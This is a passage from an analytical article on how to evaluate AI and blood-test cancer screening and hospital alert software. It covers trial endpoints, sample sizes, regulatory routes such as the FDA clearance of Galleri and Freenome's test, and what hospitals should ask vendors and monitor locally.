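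The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, used a simple rule instead of AI, but it tested the same steps from alert to treatment. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published it in *JAMA* in 2025. The computer raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three danger signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. At first, the alerts were hidden from staff on every ward in five Saudi hospitals. The researchers then made them visible on a few wards at a time, in random order, until staff on every ward could see them.

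Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts and 3.1% when they could not, according to Critical Care Reviews. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23% lower). The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and admissions with visible alerts came disproportionately from its later months. Of these patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the patients with visible alerts were sicker, the alerts could have reduced deaths even though the unadjusted death rates were similar. But the estimated size of that benefit depends on how well the adjustment accounts for changes over time.

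SCREEN also found possible harms. With visible alerts, more patients started dialysis, had a cardiac arrest call or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger. A trial that measured only how quickly patients got treatment would have missed these.

Some sepsis studies count deaths only among patients identified as having sepsis, so their death rates can mislead in the same way as survival figures. Lausanne University Hospital introduced an AI-based programme on some wards and compared them with wards without it. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that on the programme's wards, deaths fell among patients the algorithm flagged, while the number of patients recorded as having sepsis rose. If staff had started testing people with milder infections, the death rate among flagged patients could have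 fallen even if the programme saved no one.

The response to an alert may matter as much as its accuracy. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* describes earlier work in which sending alerts to nursing units did not, by itself, improve outcomes. Taj and colleagues describe two more successful arrangements. In one American emergency department, the software also notified a pharmacist, and patients with sepsis received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. In a group of 19 hospitals, specially assigned nurses reviewed the alerts remotely, and deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than in hospitals that did not yet have the system. The pharmacist study was randomised but had only 598 patients, and the 19-hospital study was not randomised.

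### Why heart monitors are a closer comparison

Hospital alerts may give only a day or two of lead time, but they have a big advantage over cancer screening because the patient is already in the hospital and a doctor can order antibiotics or intensive care within the hour. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial in which AI alerts for heart attacks cut the time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery from 96 minutes to 82. Doctors know that this treatment works and that delay is harmful. A person whose pancreas is flagged by REDMOD has no quick route to treatment, and there is no proof that treatment would help.

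A trial of heart monitors is therefore a better guide to what might happen with AI screening. Atrial fibrillation, which the AI stethoscope also looks for, can cause clots that lead to a stroke. Blood thinners greatly reduce that risk in patients diagnosed in the usual way, but many people have the condition without knowing. In the Danish LOOP trial, which Jesper Hastrup Svendsen and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2021, surgeons implanted a small monitor under the skin of 1,501 people aged 70 to 90 who had other risk factors for stroke. Another 4,503 had usual care.

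Over about five years, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 31.8% of people with monitors and 12.2% of those without, and started blood thinners in 29.7% and 13.1%. Of the people with monitors, 4.5% had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 5.6% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05). Major bleeding, the main danger of blood thinners, affected 4.3% and 3.5%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

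The monitors more than doubled both diagnosis and treatment, so doctors were acting on the results. A likely problem is that a device recording day and night picks up short, infrequent episodes that carry less risk than the atrial fibrillation doctors normally see. That would be a form of length bias and, in some patients, overdiagnosis.

LOOP doesn't show that monitoring is useless. A 20% reduction in strokes would be worthwhile, and confirming one would have taken about 12,000 people in two equal groups, twice as many as the trial had. But someone who knew only the number of new diagnoses and how well blood thinners work would probably have predicted a much larger effect.

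### How many people a cancer trial needs

Trials conventionally aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. The number of people needed is then approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the share of the control group who die, q is the share expected to die with the new test, and 7.85 comes from the 80% and the 5%. The table applies the formula to four possible trials.

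| Trial | Deaths in control group | Reduction to detect | People per group | Deaths in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for hospital patients, 90 days | 4.3% | 20% | 7,900 | 610 |
| Pancreatic screening in a high-risk group | 2.5% | 20% | 13,800 | 620 |
| Cancer screening compared with none | 0.4% | 20% | 88,000 | 630 |
| AI added to existing screening | 0.32% | 5% | 1.9 million | 11,900 |

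In every case, a trial must record a little over 600 deaths to detect a 20% reduction in mortality. The Taiwanese ECG trial recorded about that many among 16,000 patients in three months. A cancer screening trial would have to follow 176,000 people to record that many, probably for ten years or more.

In the last row, screening has already cut deaths from 0.4% to 0.32%, and AI is expected to prevent 5% of those that remain. That relative reduction is a quarter of the size of screening's, so the trial needs about 19 times as many deaths as a trial of screening itself. Deaths are also rarer, so it needs nearly 22 times as many people. That is 3.8 million participants, more than any country could easily include in a trial. England's new trial of nearly 700,000 women could detect a reduction of about 11% or more, if it splits them equally and follows them for long enough. AI would have to prevent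 considerably more than 5% of deaths for that trial to detect the effect.

A real trial would need even more people, because some of those invited don't attend. If 70% of those invited have the test and it cuts their risk of death by 20%, deaths in the whole invited group fall by only 14%. Detecting a 14% fall takes about twice as many people as detecting a 20% fall.

A trial in pancreatic cancer could be easier, because most patients die soon after diagnosis. The table's figures are for a hypothetical group with a 3% risk of the cancer over three years, as in the example based on Goenka's work. If five in six of those who develop it die during the trial, fewer than 28,000 people would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. Finding that many people at such high risk would take many hospitals, and nobody knows whether AI could reduce deaths that much. But the trial would be far smaller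 than one in breast cancer and would give a result within a few years.

### Deaths from the cancer or from any cause

The table shows only deaths from the screened cancer for the screening trials, but deaths from any cause for the hospital trial. Researchers disagree about whether screening trials should also count deaths from any cause, and a 2023 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Michael Bretthauer and colleagues intensified the disagreement.

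Bretthauer and colleagues used randomised trials with 2.1 million participants to estimate how much longer people live if they are offered screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do cancer screening exams really extend patients' lives?* reports that sigmoidoscopy, which examines the lower part of the bowel, added 110 days on average (range 0 to 274). Mammography added 0 days (from 190 lost to 237 gained) and lung CT added 107 (from 286 lost to 430 gained). The researchers concluded that current evidence doesn't support the claim that these tests save lives, with the possible exception of sigmoidoscopy, but they did not call for an end to screening.

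This argument is weak because the ranges are so wide. If screening lowers a woman's lifetime risk of dying from breast cancer from 2.5% to 2%, and each woman saved lives another 13 years, the average gain across everyone screened is 24 days. Those figures are plausible for a worthwhile programme, but a study that can't distinguish a loss of 190 days from a gain of 237 can't detect a gain that small.

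Counting all deaths also makes trials much larger. In the trial with 88,000 people per group, suppose that 10% of the control group die of any cause during follow-up, including the 0.4% who die of the cancer. Preventing a fifth of the cancer deaths lowers the total only from 10% to 9.92%. Detecting that difference would take 2.2 million people per group, about 25 times as many, because chance variation in deaths that screening can't affect obscures the small drop in cancer deaths.

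If screening reduces deaths from a cancer but doesn't lengthen life, it must increase deaths from other causes. Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, looked for such an increase in 17 trials with 1.3 million participants. Deaths from causes other than the target cancer were 0.2% higher with screening (confidence interval 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher). They argue that because screening hardly changed other deaths, a proven fall in deaths from the cancer means that screening saves lives.

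How convincing this is depends partly on the cancer. The table, with figures from Lei and colleagues, shows each cancer's share of all deaths in the control groups and how far total deaths would fall if screening prevented a fifth of the deaths from that cancer.

| Trials | Target cancer's share of all deaths | Fall in all deaths if screening prevents a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 3.5% | 0.7% |
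| Prostate | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Breast | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Lung, high-risk people | 25.6% | 5.1% |

The possible benefit of screening is larger than a 0.9% rise in other deaths for breast and lung cancer, but slightly smaller than that for bowel and prostate cancer. For those two, the confidence interval alone can't rule out that screening does as much harm as good.

The pooled figure also comes mostly from bowel screening, which supplied about two-thirds of the deaths in the screened groups. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that removing a polyp has different risks from breast radiotherapy. Based on the counts from the two breast trials alone, other deaths were about 1.3% higher with screening, with a confidence interval from roughly 2% lower to 5% higher. That interval is too wide to exclude a harm that cancels the benefit, and the interval for the lung trials is even wider.

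On established tests, Lei and colleagues still have the better argument, for a reason that doesn't depend on pooling. If 10% of people die during a trial, a 1% relative rise in other deaths means that screening kills about one participant in 1,000. Only a small minority of participants have surgery or radiotherapy because of screening, so a good share of them would have to die from the treatment, and doctors would probably notice. Two of the paper's five authors, Sasieni and Duffy, also wrote the defence of late-stage cancer as an endpoint, so they are not neutral in this dispute.

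A count of cancer deaths leaves out a patient who dies of heart disease years after radiotherapy for a harmless tumour. It also depends on someone deciding correctly what each person died of. A doctor may put cancer on the death certificate of a patient known to have had it, even if something else was the cause. This makes screening look worse, because screening increases the number of patients known to have had cancer. Recording a death after cancer surgery as a heart attack makes screening look better. A count of all deaths avoids these errors, but it will usually miss a real benefit unless the cancer causes a large share of the deaths, as lung cancer does among heavy smokers.

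In an editorial on Bretthauer's paper, H. Gilbert Welch and Tanujit Dey agreed that trials of screening for a single cancer can't feasibly measure deaths from all causes. They argued that trials of tests that screen for many cancers at once could, because together those cancers cause far more deaths, and that such trials are also the way to find out how often the tests cause harm. But the NHS-Galleri trial may be too small to measure cancer deaths reliably, let alone deaths from all causes.

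For most AI screening tools, the practical course is to report deaths from the cancer and deaths from other causes separately, as Lei and colleagues did. This would be particularly important for a tool like REDMOD. If a surgeon removed part of a healthy pancreas because of a false alarm and the patient died, a count of pancreatic cancer deaths would not include that death.

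## Which endpoints regulators and hospitals should require

A company can sell cancer-detection AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union without showing that it prevents deaths. Regulators mostly ask whether the software is accurate and leave insurers, screening committees and hospitals to decide whether that accuracy helps patients.

### How imaging AI reaches American hospitals

Most imaging AI goes through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. For software that helps find cancer, the main evidence is usually a reader study. A dozen or more radiologists read a few hundred stored scans with and without the software, and the company reports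 how much their AUC improves. The older device may have won clearance through its similarity to a still older one, so a whole line of products can reach hospitals without anyone having studied patients' outcomes.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in 2025. About three-quarters were for radiology, and nearly all had come through 510(k).

In 1998, the FDA required full premarket approval for the first computer-aided detection system for mammography. In January 2020, it moved such software into a lower-risk class that needs only clearance, although large studies had by then found no benefit from it in practice.

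The maker of a product with nothing similar on the market can apply for De Novo classification. The FDA used this route in 2021 to authorise GI Genius, the first AI for finding polyps during colonoscopy, based on a randomised trial in Italy that counted adenomas. Makers of later products can get clearance by showing that their products are similar to GI Genius.

Premarket approval is the FDA's most stringent review for medical devices, according to Reuters. The company's own studies must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, but for a screening test, "effective" can simply mean accurate.

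Two regulatory changes in 2026 did not alter these standards of evidence. In January the FDA loosened its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, but software that analyses medical images still counts as a device by law. The revised quality-system regulation that took effect in February governs how companies design and make devices.

### Freenome's blood test

On 24 July 2026 the FDA gave premarket approval to SimpleScreen CRC, a blood test for bowel cancer made by the American company Freenome. Like Galleri, it looks for methylation on fragments of DNA, and a machine-learning classifier turns the pattern into a positive or negative result. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026) sets out the evidence.

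Freenome trained the classifier on 5,168 samples, then tested it on people aged 45 and over who were at average risk and due for a screening colonoscopy. Participants gave blood before the colonoscopy, so the researchers could check every result, positive or negative, against what the doctor found. This design is much better than an archive study's because it enrolled people in advance and included a realistic share of cancers. Of the 27,010 people with usable results, 72 had bowel cancer and 2,567 had advanced precancerous growths. The table shows the results per 10,000 people.

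| | Found by colonoscopy | Positive blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 27 | 21 |
| Advanced precancerous growth | 950 | 119 |
| Neither | 9,023 | 765 |

The test detected 79% of the cancers but only 16 of the 28 at stage I. Of the people with a positive result, 2.3% had cancer and another 13.1% had an advanced precancerous growth.

Accuracy is stronger evidence of benefit for this test than it would be for REDMOD. Randomised trials have shown that screening for bowel cancer with stool tests or sigmoidoscopy reduces deaths, and a positive blood test leads to a colonoscopy, as a positive stool test does. If a new test finds the same disease and doctors treat it in the same way, it should also reduce deaths. But part of the benefit of bowel screening comes from removing growths before they turn into cancer, and this test misses seven in eight advanced precancerous growths. In a 2014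 study by Thomas Imperiale and colleagues, a standard stool test found about 74% of cancers and 24% of advanced precancerous growths, so the blood test appears to find about half as many of these growths.

Whether the test prevents deaths also depends on who takes it. The FDA justified approval on the grounds that about a third of eligible Americans are not up to date with bowel screening and some of them may accept a blood test. It also recognises the risk that some people will choose the blood test instead of a colonoscopy. Based on the figures in the table, testing 10,000 people who would otherwise have had no test finds 119 advanced growths, but 831 fewer are found when 10,000 people switch from colonoscopy to the blood test. Each person who switches therefore cancels the gain from about seven who were previously unscreened. Repeating the blood test would narrow the gap, but according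 to the summary, nobody has studied the benefits and risks of repeated testing.

The FDA did not consult its advisory panel because the application largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed. It required a study after approval, in which people who test negative will have a second blood test and a colonoscopy three years later. At least 1,000 people must have both results. At the rate in the original study, about three in 1,000 people would have bowel cancer, and probably fewer after a negative test, so Freenome will need to enrol many more people to measure sensitivity for cancer. The study's listed measures do not include deaths or stage at diagnosis.

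### Britain and the European Union

Britain separates permission to sell a device from the decision to offer it as screening. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in all four nations, applies criteria based on those of Wilson and Jungner. For a new programme, it looks for high-quality randomised trials showing that screening reduces deaths or illness. It also reviews major changes to existing programmes. It commissioned a review of AI in breast screening, which Karoline Freeman and colleagues published in *The BMJ* in 2021. They found 12 studies, none of which had measured AI's accuracy prospectively in screening practice, and judged the evidence too weak to support its use. England's new trial should provide some of the missing evidence.

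The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Through early value assessment, it can recommend a promising product for use while hospitals collect more evidence. In 2023 it declined to do this for AI that reads chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer, and asked for more research first. Hospitals already using the software could continue only if they evaluated it and a clinician also reviewed the images. In 2025 NICE said hospitals could use several programs that help find broken bones while they collected more evidence. The difference is reasonable because a doctor will often find a missed fracture within days, when the patient comes back in pain, but it can take years to learn whether finding a lung cancer earlier helped.

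In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software under the Medical Device Regulation (blood tests come under a companion regulation). Manufacturers must show a clinical benefit, but the regulation's definition includes outcomes "related to diagnosis", so they can meet the requirement with evidence of accuracy.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most medical AI that a notified body must assess. Companies will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay matters for safety and transparency, but the Act does not require developers to show that patients live longer.

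### The vote on Galleri

GRAIL's application for Galleri required the FDA's advisers to decide how much an accurate test is worth without proof that it helps. American laboratories don't need FDA approval to sell tests they run themselves, and GRAIL has sold Galleri on this basis since 2021. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA advisers to weigh cancer blood test* names Providence and Mercy among the health systems that have already built programmes around it. Patients typically pay $700 or more. Approval would change who pays for the test more than whether people can get it, since it could lead to coverage by Medicare and private insurers.

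GRAIL asked for approval of Galleri as screening for the "early detection" of many cancers in adults aged 50 or older, according to FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The ten advisers met on 23 September 2026, at most three weeks after NHS-Galleri's researchers published results showing that the test had failed to reduce late-stage cancers. The advisers also had results from an American study of more than 35,000 people, in which 287 people tested positive and about 60% of them had cancer.

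Mogensen reports in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle on track to FDA approval* that the panel voted three times. All ten members agreed that the test was safe. On whether it was effective, six voted yes and four no. On whether its benefits outweighed its risks, seven voted yes and two no, with one abstention. At least one member must therefore have voted that the benefits outweighed the risks even though they had voted that GRAIL had not shown the test to be effective.

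ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) quotes Victor van Berkel, a surgeon on the panel, calling his yes vote "a hopeful rather than an accurate one". He argued that finding more early-stage cancers of kinds that doctors can't now screen for would eventually have some benefit. He may be right, but his argument assumes that earlier treatment postpones death, which is the third premise of the argument for early detection. NHS-Galleri was meant to provide evidence for that premise.

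The panel also objected to the word "early", because GRAIL had not shown that the test was effective for early detection. They wanted patients to know that a negative result doesn't rule out cancer and that the test doesn't replace mammograms or colonoscopies. The FDA's chief reviewer pointed out that the test had missed two-thirds of the cancers diagnosed over the following year. Diana Zuckerman of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research warned that people with a negative result might wait a little longer before seeing a doctor about symptoms. GRAIL's supporters stressed that the test can detect cancers that have no screening test, such as liver and ovarian cancer. But in the earlier UKCTOCS trial, screening detected ovarian cancer earlier without significantly reducing deaths from it.

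GRAIL gave the panel no data showing fewer cancer deaths, and the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in deciding on approval, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). If so, approval would mean that Galleri detects cancer with few false alarms, which the evidence supports. Patients and insurers could easily take it as evidence of clinical benefit too. The FDA generally follows its panels but doesn't have to. It had not announced a decision by early December, and GRAIL's chief executive expects approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

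### What the 2023 panel wanted

The FDA had asked the same committee in November 2023 how companies should study tests that screen for many cancers at once. The members took no votes, but FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2023) records broad agreement that the studies should be randomised trials with a control group receiving the usual screening. Members also broadly agreed that specificity above 99% might be necessary and that researchers should fix the follow-up for positive results in advance. They disagreed about whether deaths from cancer should be the primary endpoint.

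The panel generally agreed that a company could justify the word "early" by showing that its test shifted cancers to an earlier stage, or found them while doctors could still aim for a cure. GRAIL ran a trial of the kind the panel had described, and the number of late-stage cancers did not fall. Refusing the word in 2026 was therefore consistent with the 2023 advice. Galleri met the standard for specificity. In the American study, about 115 of more than 35,000 people (roughly 0.3%) had a false alarm.

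The 2023 panel was sceptical about using medical records in place of a trial. Its members accepted that these records could add to the evidence once a test was on sale, but not that they could show a reduction in cancer deaths. Their doubts are relevant to a study that GRAIL and the agency that runs Medicare are conducting among Medicare patients. The study may show how often the test leads to a diagnosis and what the follow-up involves. But people who choose a cancer blood test probably differ in health from those who don't, so comparing their death rates would provide only weak evidence for or against the test.

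### Matching the endpoint to the claim

The two panels had to consider only one kind of test, but AI is used in many ways. Requiring every product to undergo a trial that counts deaths would needlessly block some useful ones. The evidence required should depend on what the developer claims.

| Claim | Main endpoint | Study needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace a reader in a programme already proven to save lives | Interval and advanced cancers no more common, within a preset margin | Randomised trial that includes the next screening round |
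| AI helps a proven programme find more of the cancers that matter | Fewer advanced cancers per person, with an estimate of overdiagnosis | Randomised trial over at least two rounds |
| AI makes it worth screening for a new disease, or re-reading scans made for other reasons | Deaths from the disease, or a surrogate proven for that disease | Randomised trial |
| AI warns that a patient is in immediate danger | Deaths and serious complications among everyone admitted | Randomised rollout |

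Earlier trials showed that mammography screening prevents some deaths, so AI that takes over a radiologist's work only has to preserve that benefit. MASAI largely met this standard by showing non-inferiority for interval cancers, but the results of the next screening round are still to come. Those results matter because a cancer missed by both the AI and the radiologist may not cause symptoms for years, and could be larger when it appears on the next mammogram.

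The non-inferiority margin deserves more attention than it usually gets. MASAI allowed up to 20% more interval cancers than the standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women. In a service that screens two million women a year, a result at that limit would mean about 700 more interval cancers annually. A service short of radiologists might accept that risk if the alternative was to cancel appointments, but it should see the margin as a number of cancers before agreeing to it.

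Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a hospital replaces its software five times, and each new version leads to 4% more interval cancers than the one before. Every version would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but the last would lead to 22% more than the original two radiologists. Developers should therefore compare each version with the original standard of care.

A higher detection rate doesn't show that finding more cancers with AI helps patients, because overdiagnosis also raises the rate. A fall in advanced cancers per person is better evidence, because it is less likely to happen unless some patients benefit. The trial should cover at least two screening rounds, and researchers must still screen the control group without AI in the second, or they won't be able to estimate overdiagnosis.

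Such a trial is feasible. In MASAI, the AI group had about 15% fewer tumours over 2 cm, a difference that could be due to chance. If large tumours were equally common in a second round, a trial would need about 180,000 women per group to confirm a reduction of that size, according to the usual sample-size formula. England's trial is big enough if it divides its nearly 700,000 women evenly, but it would have to follow them through another round, three years after the first.

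For colonoscopy, the equivalent endpoint is the number of bowel cancers that appear before the next examination is due, not the number of adenomas found.

**Screening for something new.** No earlier trial shows that treating pancreatic cancer found by REDMOD would save lives, so REDMOD has no proven benefit to preserve. The same applies to any tool that re-reads old scans for a disease the doctor wasn't looking for. These tools need a trial that measures deaths, unless earlier trials of the same cancer have shown that a surrogate endpoint predicts them. Stage at diagnosis is arguably such a surrogate for lung cancer. No trials have shown one for pancreatic cancer, and so many patients die soon after diagnosis that measuring deaths would not take much longer than measuring a surrogate.

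Researchers could test re-reading tools efficiently by running the software on everyone's scans but showing the results to doctors for only a random half of the patients, as the Taiwanese ECG team did. They could then compare deaths among flagged patients in the two groups and ignore unflagged patients, whose care would be the same either way. If the software has a sensitivity of 73% and the cancers it misses are as deadly as those it finds, such a trial would need about 27% fewer scans than one comparing all patients.

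This design leaves some flags hidden. That is defensible for REDMOD, because a flagged patient in a high-risk group has only about a 4% chance of having the cancer and no proven treatment path. It would be much harder to defend for Galleri, where more than half of people with a positive result have cancer. NHS-Galleri avoided the problem by storing the control group's blood without testing it.

Hospitals can learn within months whether an alert for an immediate danger, such as sepsis or heart trouble, reduces deaths, so they have little excuse for relying on accuracy. They should randomly choose which wards get the alert first and keep the others without it as a comparison until the study ends. Switching wards over one at a time makes the results depend on adjustments for the date, as happened in the Saudi sepsis trial during the pandemic. Researchers should also count every death within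 a fixed period, including deaths after a transfer to intensive care.

A product can move from one row of the table to another even if its code doesn't change. If a hospital buys software to replace a reader and then lowers the threshold to find more cancers, the evidence for the original use does not cover the new use.

The FDA could approve an accurate test before this evidence arrives but limit its label to what the company has shown, as the panel recommended for Galleri. Medicare, NICE and the screening committees could then require the endpoints in the table before paying for routine use.

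### Delay and cost

If a tool would prevent 100 deaths a year, waiting ten years for trial results could lead to up to 1,000 preventable deaths. Supporters of early adoption are right to count those deaths, but nobody knows before the trial whether the tool would prevent them. LOOP and UKCTOCS both tested ideas that had looked very likely to succeed, but screening did not significantly reduce strokes in LOOP or ovarian cancer deaths in UKCTOCS.

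Health services can shorten the wait by paying for a new tool only for patients who take part in a study. Medicare did this for an operation that removes diseased lung tissue from people with emphysema. Surgeons had performed it enthusiastically in the early 1990s, before Medicare restricted payment to patients in a randomised trial. In 2001 the trial's researchers reported that 16% of the highest-risk patients who had the operation died within 30 days, compared with none of those who had medical treatment instead.

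Temporary payment under conditional coverage tends to become permanent. A company with a steady income from its product has little reason to finish a study that could end that income. Payers should therefore set a date on which coverage lapses unless the results have arrived, and decide in advance what result would justify renewal.

Randomised rollout involves even less delay. No health service can install software everywhere on the same day, so some hospitals or patients will have to wait, and choosing them at random makes the rollout a trial. Finland introduced bowel screening this way from 2004, inviting a randomly chosen half of the eligible age groups. By 2012 it had randomised about 360,000 people. Janne Pitkäniemi and colleagues reported in 2015 that bowel cancer deaths were about the same in the two groups after a median of 4.5 years. That was too soon to rule out a later benefit,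 but with a conventional launch Finland would have had no fair comparison.

The method works best when the effect appears quickly. If every hospital has the software within two years, researchers can still follow the people screened during those two years, but the control group will start to benefit from AI at its next screen. A rollout meant to measure cancer deaths therefore has to be slow, which brings back some of the delay.

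The cost of a trial is a weaker objection for tools that health services plan to use on millions of people. The British government announced £11 million for England's breast screening trial, or about £16 per woman. Computer-aided detection was still adding over $400 million a year to American health costs after large studies had failed to find a benefit. A small company developing a pancreatic cancer tool would struggle more, because a trial with repeated scans for tens of thousands of high-risk people could easily cost more than the company is worth. Public funders or insurers would have to pay for much of it, and they have good reason to, because they will pay for the scans and operations if hospitals adopt the tool without a trial.

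### Software that changes during the trial

Long trials can still be useful when a newer version of the AI replaces the tested one before the results arrive, although developers sometimes argue that this makes them pointless. Much of what a trial tests doesn't depend on the version, such as whether doctors act on the AI's flags and whether earlier treatment helps the flagged patients. Surgery and drugs also change during long trials, and doctors still use the results.

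A bridging study compares a new version of the AI with the one used in the trial. Researchers run both on the trial's stored images, for which they already know who developed cancer, who had an interval cancer and who died. If the new version flags nearly all the cancers that the old one did, with no more false alarms, the trial's result should still apply.

Which cancers a new software version detects matters more than its overall accuracy. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions of the software used in MASAI, the newer one gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to slightly fewer of the interval cancers. That result would support using the newer version to replace a reader, but not claiming that it further reduces interval cancers. If a new version's extra detections were mostly tiny or low-grade tumours, it would need new evidence on overdiagnosis,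 however accurate it was overall.

Like any archive study, a bridging study on stored images can't show how radiologists will respond to a new display or whether the threshold will suit newer scanners. A short period of live use, with outcomes such as recall rates that hospitals can measure within weeks, would largely fill these gaps.

The FDA lets companies submit a plan for future changes with their original application. The plan describes the changes the company may make to the software and how it will test them, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. Regulators could require these plans to include a bridging study on images from the outcome trial, rather than only on a test set the company chooses.

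### What a hospital should ask the vendor

A hospital often has to decide before regulators or screening committees have settled these questions. It can learn a good deal from a few specific requests:

1. Which version and threshold did the company test, and will the hospital get the same ones?
2. How many people with the disease were in the test, and did researchers collect the cases from an archive or enrol people in advance?
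3. How many flags, and how many true cases, should the hospital expect per 1,000 of its own patients?
4. What happened to patients in a group that used the software, compared with a group that did not?
5. Among the extra cancers found, how many were in situ or low grade, and did the number of advanced cancers fall?
6. How will the company test updates, and can the hospital refuse one?

The answer to the third question should use the hospital's own prevalence, since a positive predictive value from an enriched test set can be many times too high. Many vendors will have no answer to the fourth question. The hospital could still buy the software to save time, but it shouldn't tell patients that the software saves lives.

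The hospital also needs a plan for the people the software flags. In 2023 the FDA's panel described screening as the test plus all the care that follows until doctors settle the diagnosis. Someone must be responsible for contacting each flagged patient, and the hospital needs enough scanner time and specialists to examine them. The Ningbo hospital found more patients needing follow-up than its staff could contact. If a hospital can't investigate the number of flags it expects, it should raise the software's threshold for flagging patients or not start using it.

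Before using the software on patients, the hospital should run it in the background for a few weeks without showing doctors the results. In London, a trial like this showed that the threshold for Google's system was far too low. The contract should allow for this trial and let the hospital leave without penalty if the software performs much worse than promised.

### What to track locally

A single hospital can spot some problems quickly but will never be able to spot others. The table is for a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year, with the interval cancer and detection rates of MASAI's standard group and an assumed recall rate of 4%. The last column gives roughly the smallest change, taken as two standard deviations, that could be distinguished from chance in one year of screening.

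| Measure | Expected number | Smallest change that would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 400 | 10% |
| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 28% |
| Interval cancers in the next two years | 18 | 48% |

The clinic can therefore rely on its own recall rate to detect a faulty threshold, and should check the rate every week at first. It should report it separately for each scanner model, because new equipment can shift the scores. But the clinic's interval cancers could rise by a third without anyone noticing. Ten such clinics that pooled their results could detect a change of about 15%, so hospitals should send their data to a shared registry and link it to cancer records. Without that link, they won't learn about women diagnosed elsewhere.

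Hospitals should also record what doctors do with each flag. If doctors reject nearly all of them, the software is probably adding work without changing care, but if they accept nearly all of them, they may have stopped checking. For every accepted flag, the hospital should record the time to diagnosis and treatment, the final diagnosis, and any harm from follow-up tests. If the tool re-reads scans for pancreatic cancer, the hospital should also count the operations in which surgeons removed tissue that turned out to be healthy.

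For cancers, the useful figure is the number of advanced cases per 1,000 people screened, not the share of cases found at an advanced stage. For sepsis or heart alerts, the useful figure is deaths among all admitted patients, compared with deaths on wards that don't yet have the software.

Finally, radiologists should read a sample of cases without AI every few months. Their accuracy on those cases will show whether they are losing skill, as the colonoscopy doctors may have done, and whether the hospital could still screen safely if it had to switch the software off.
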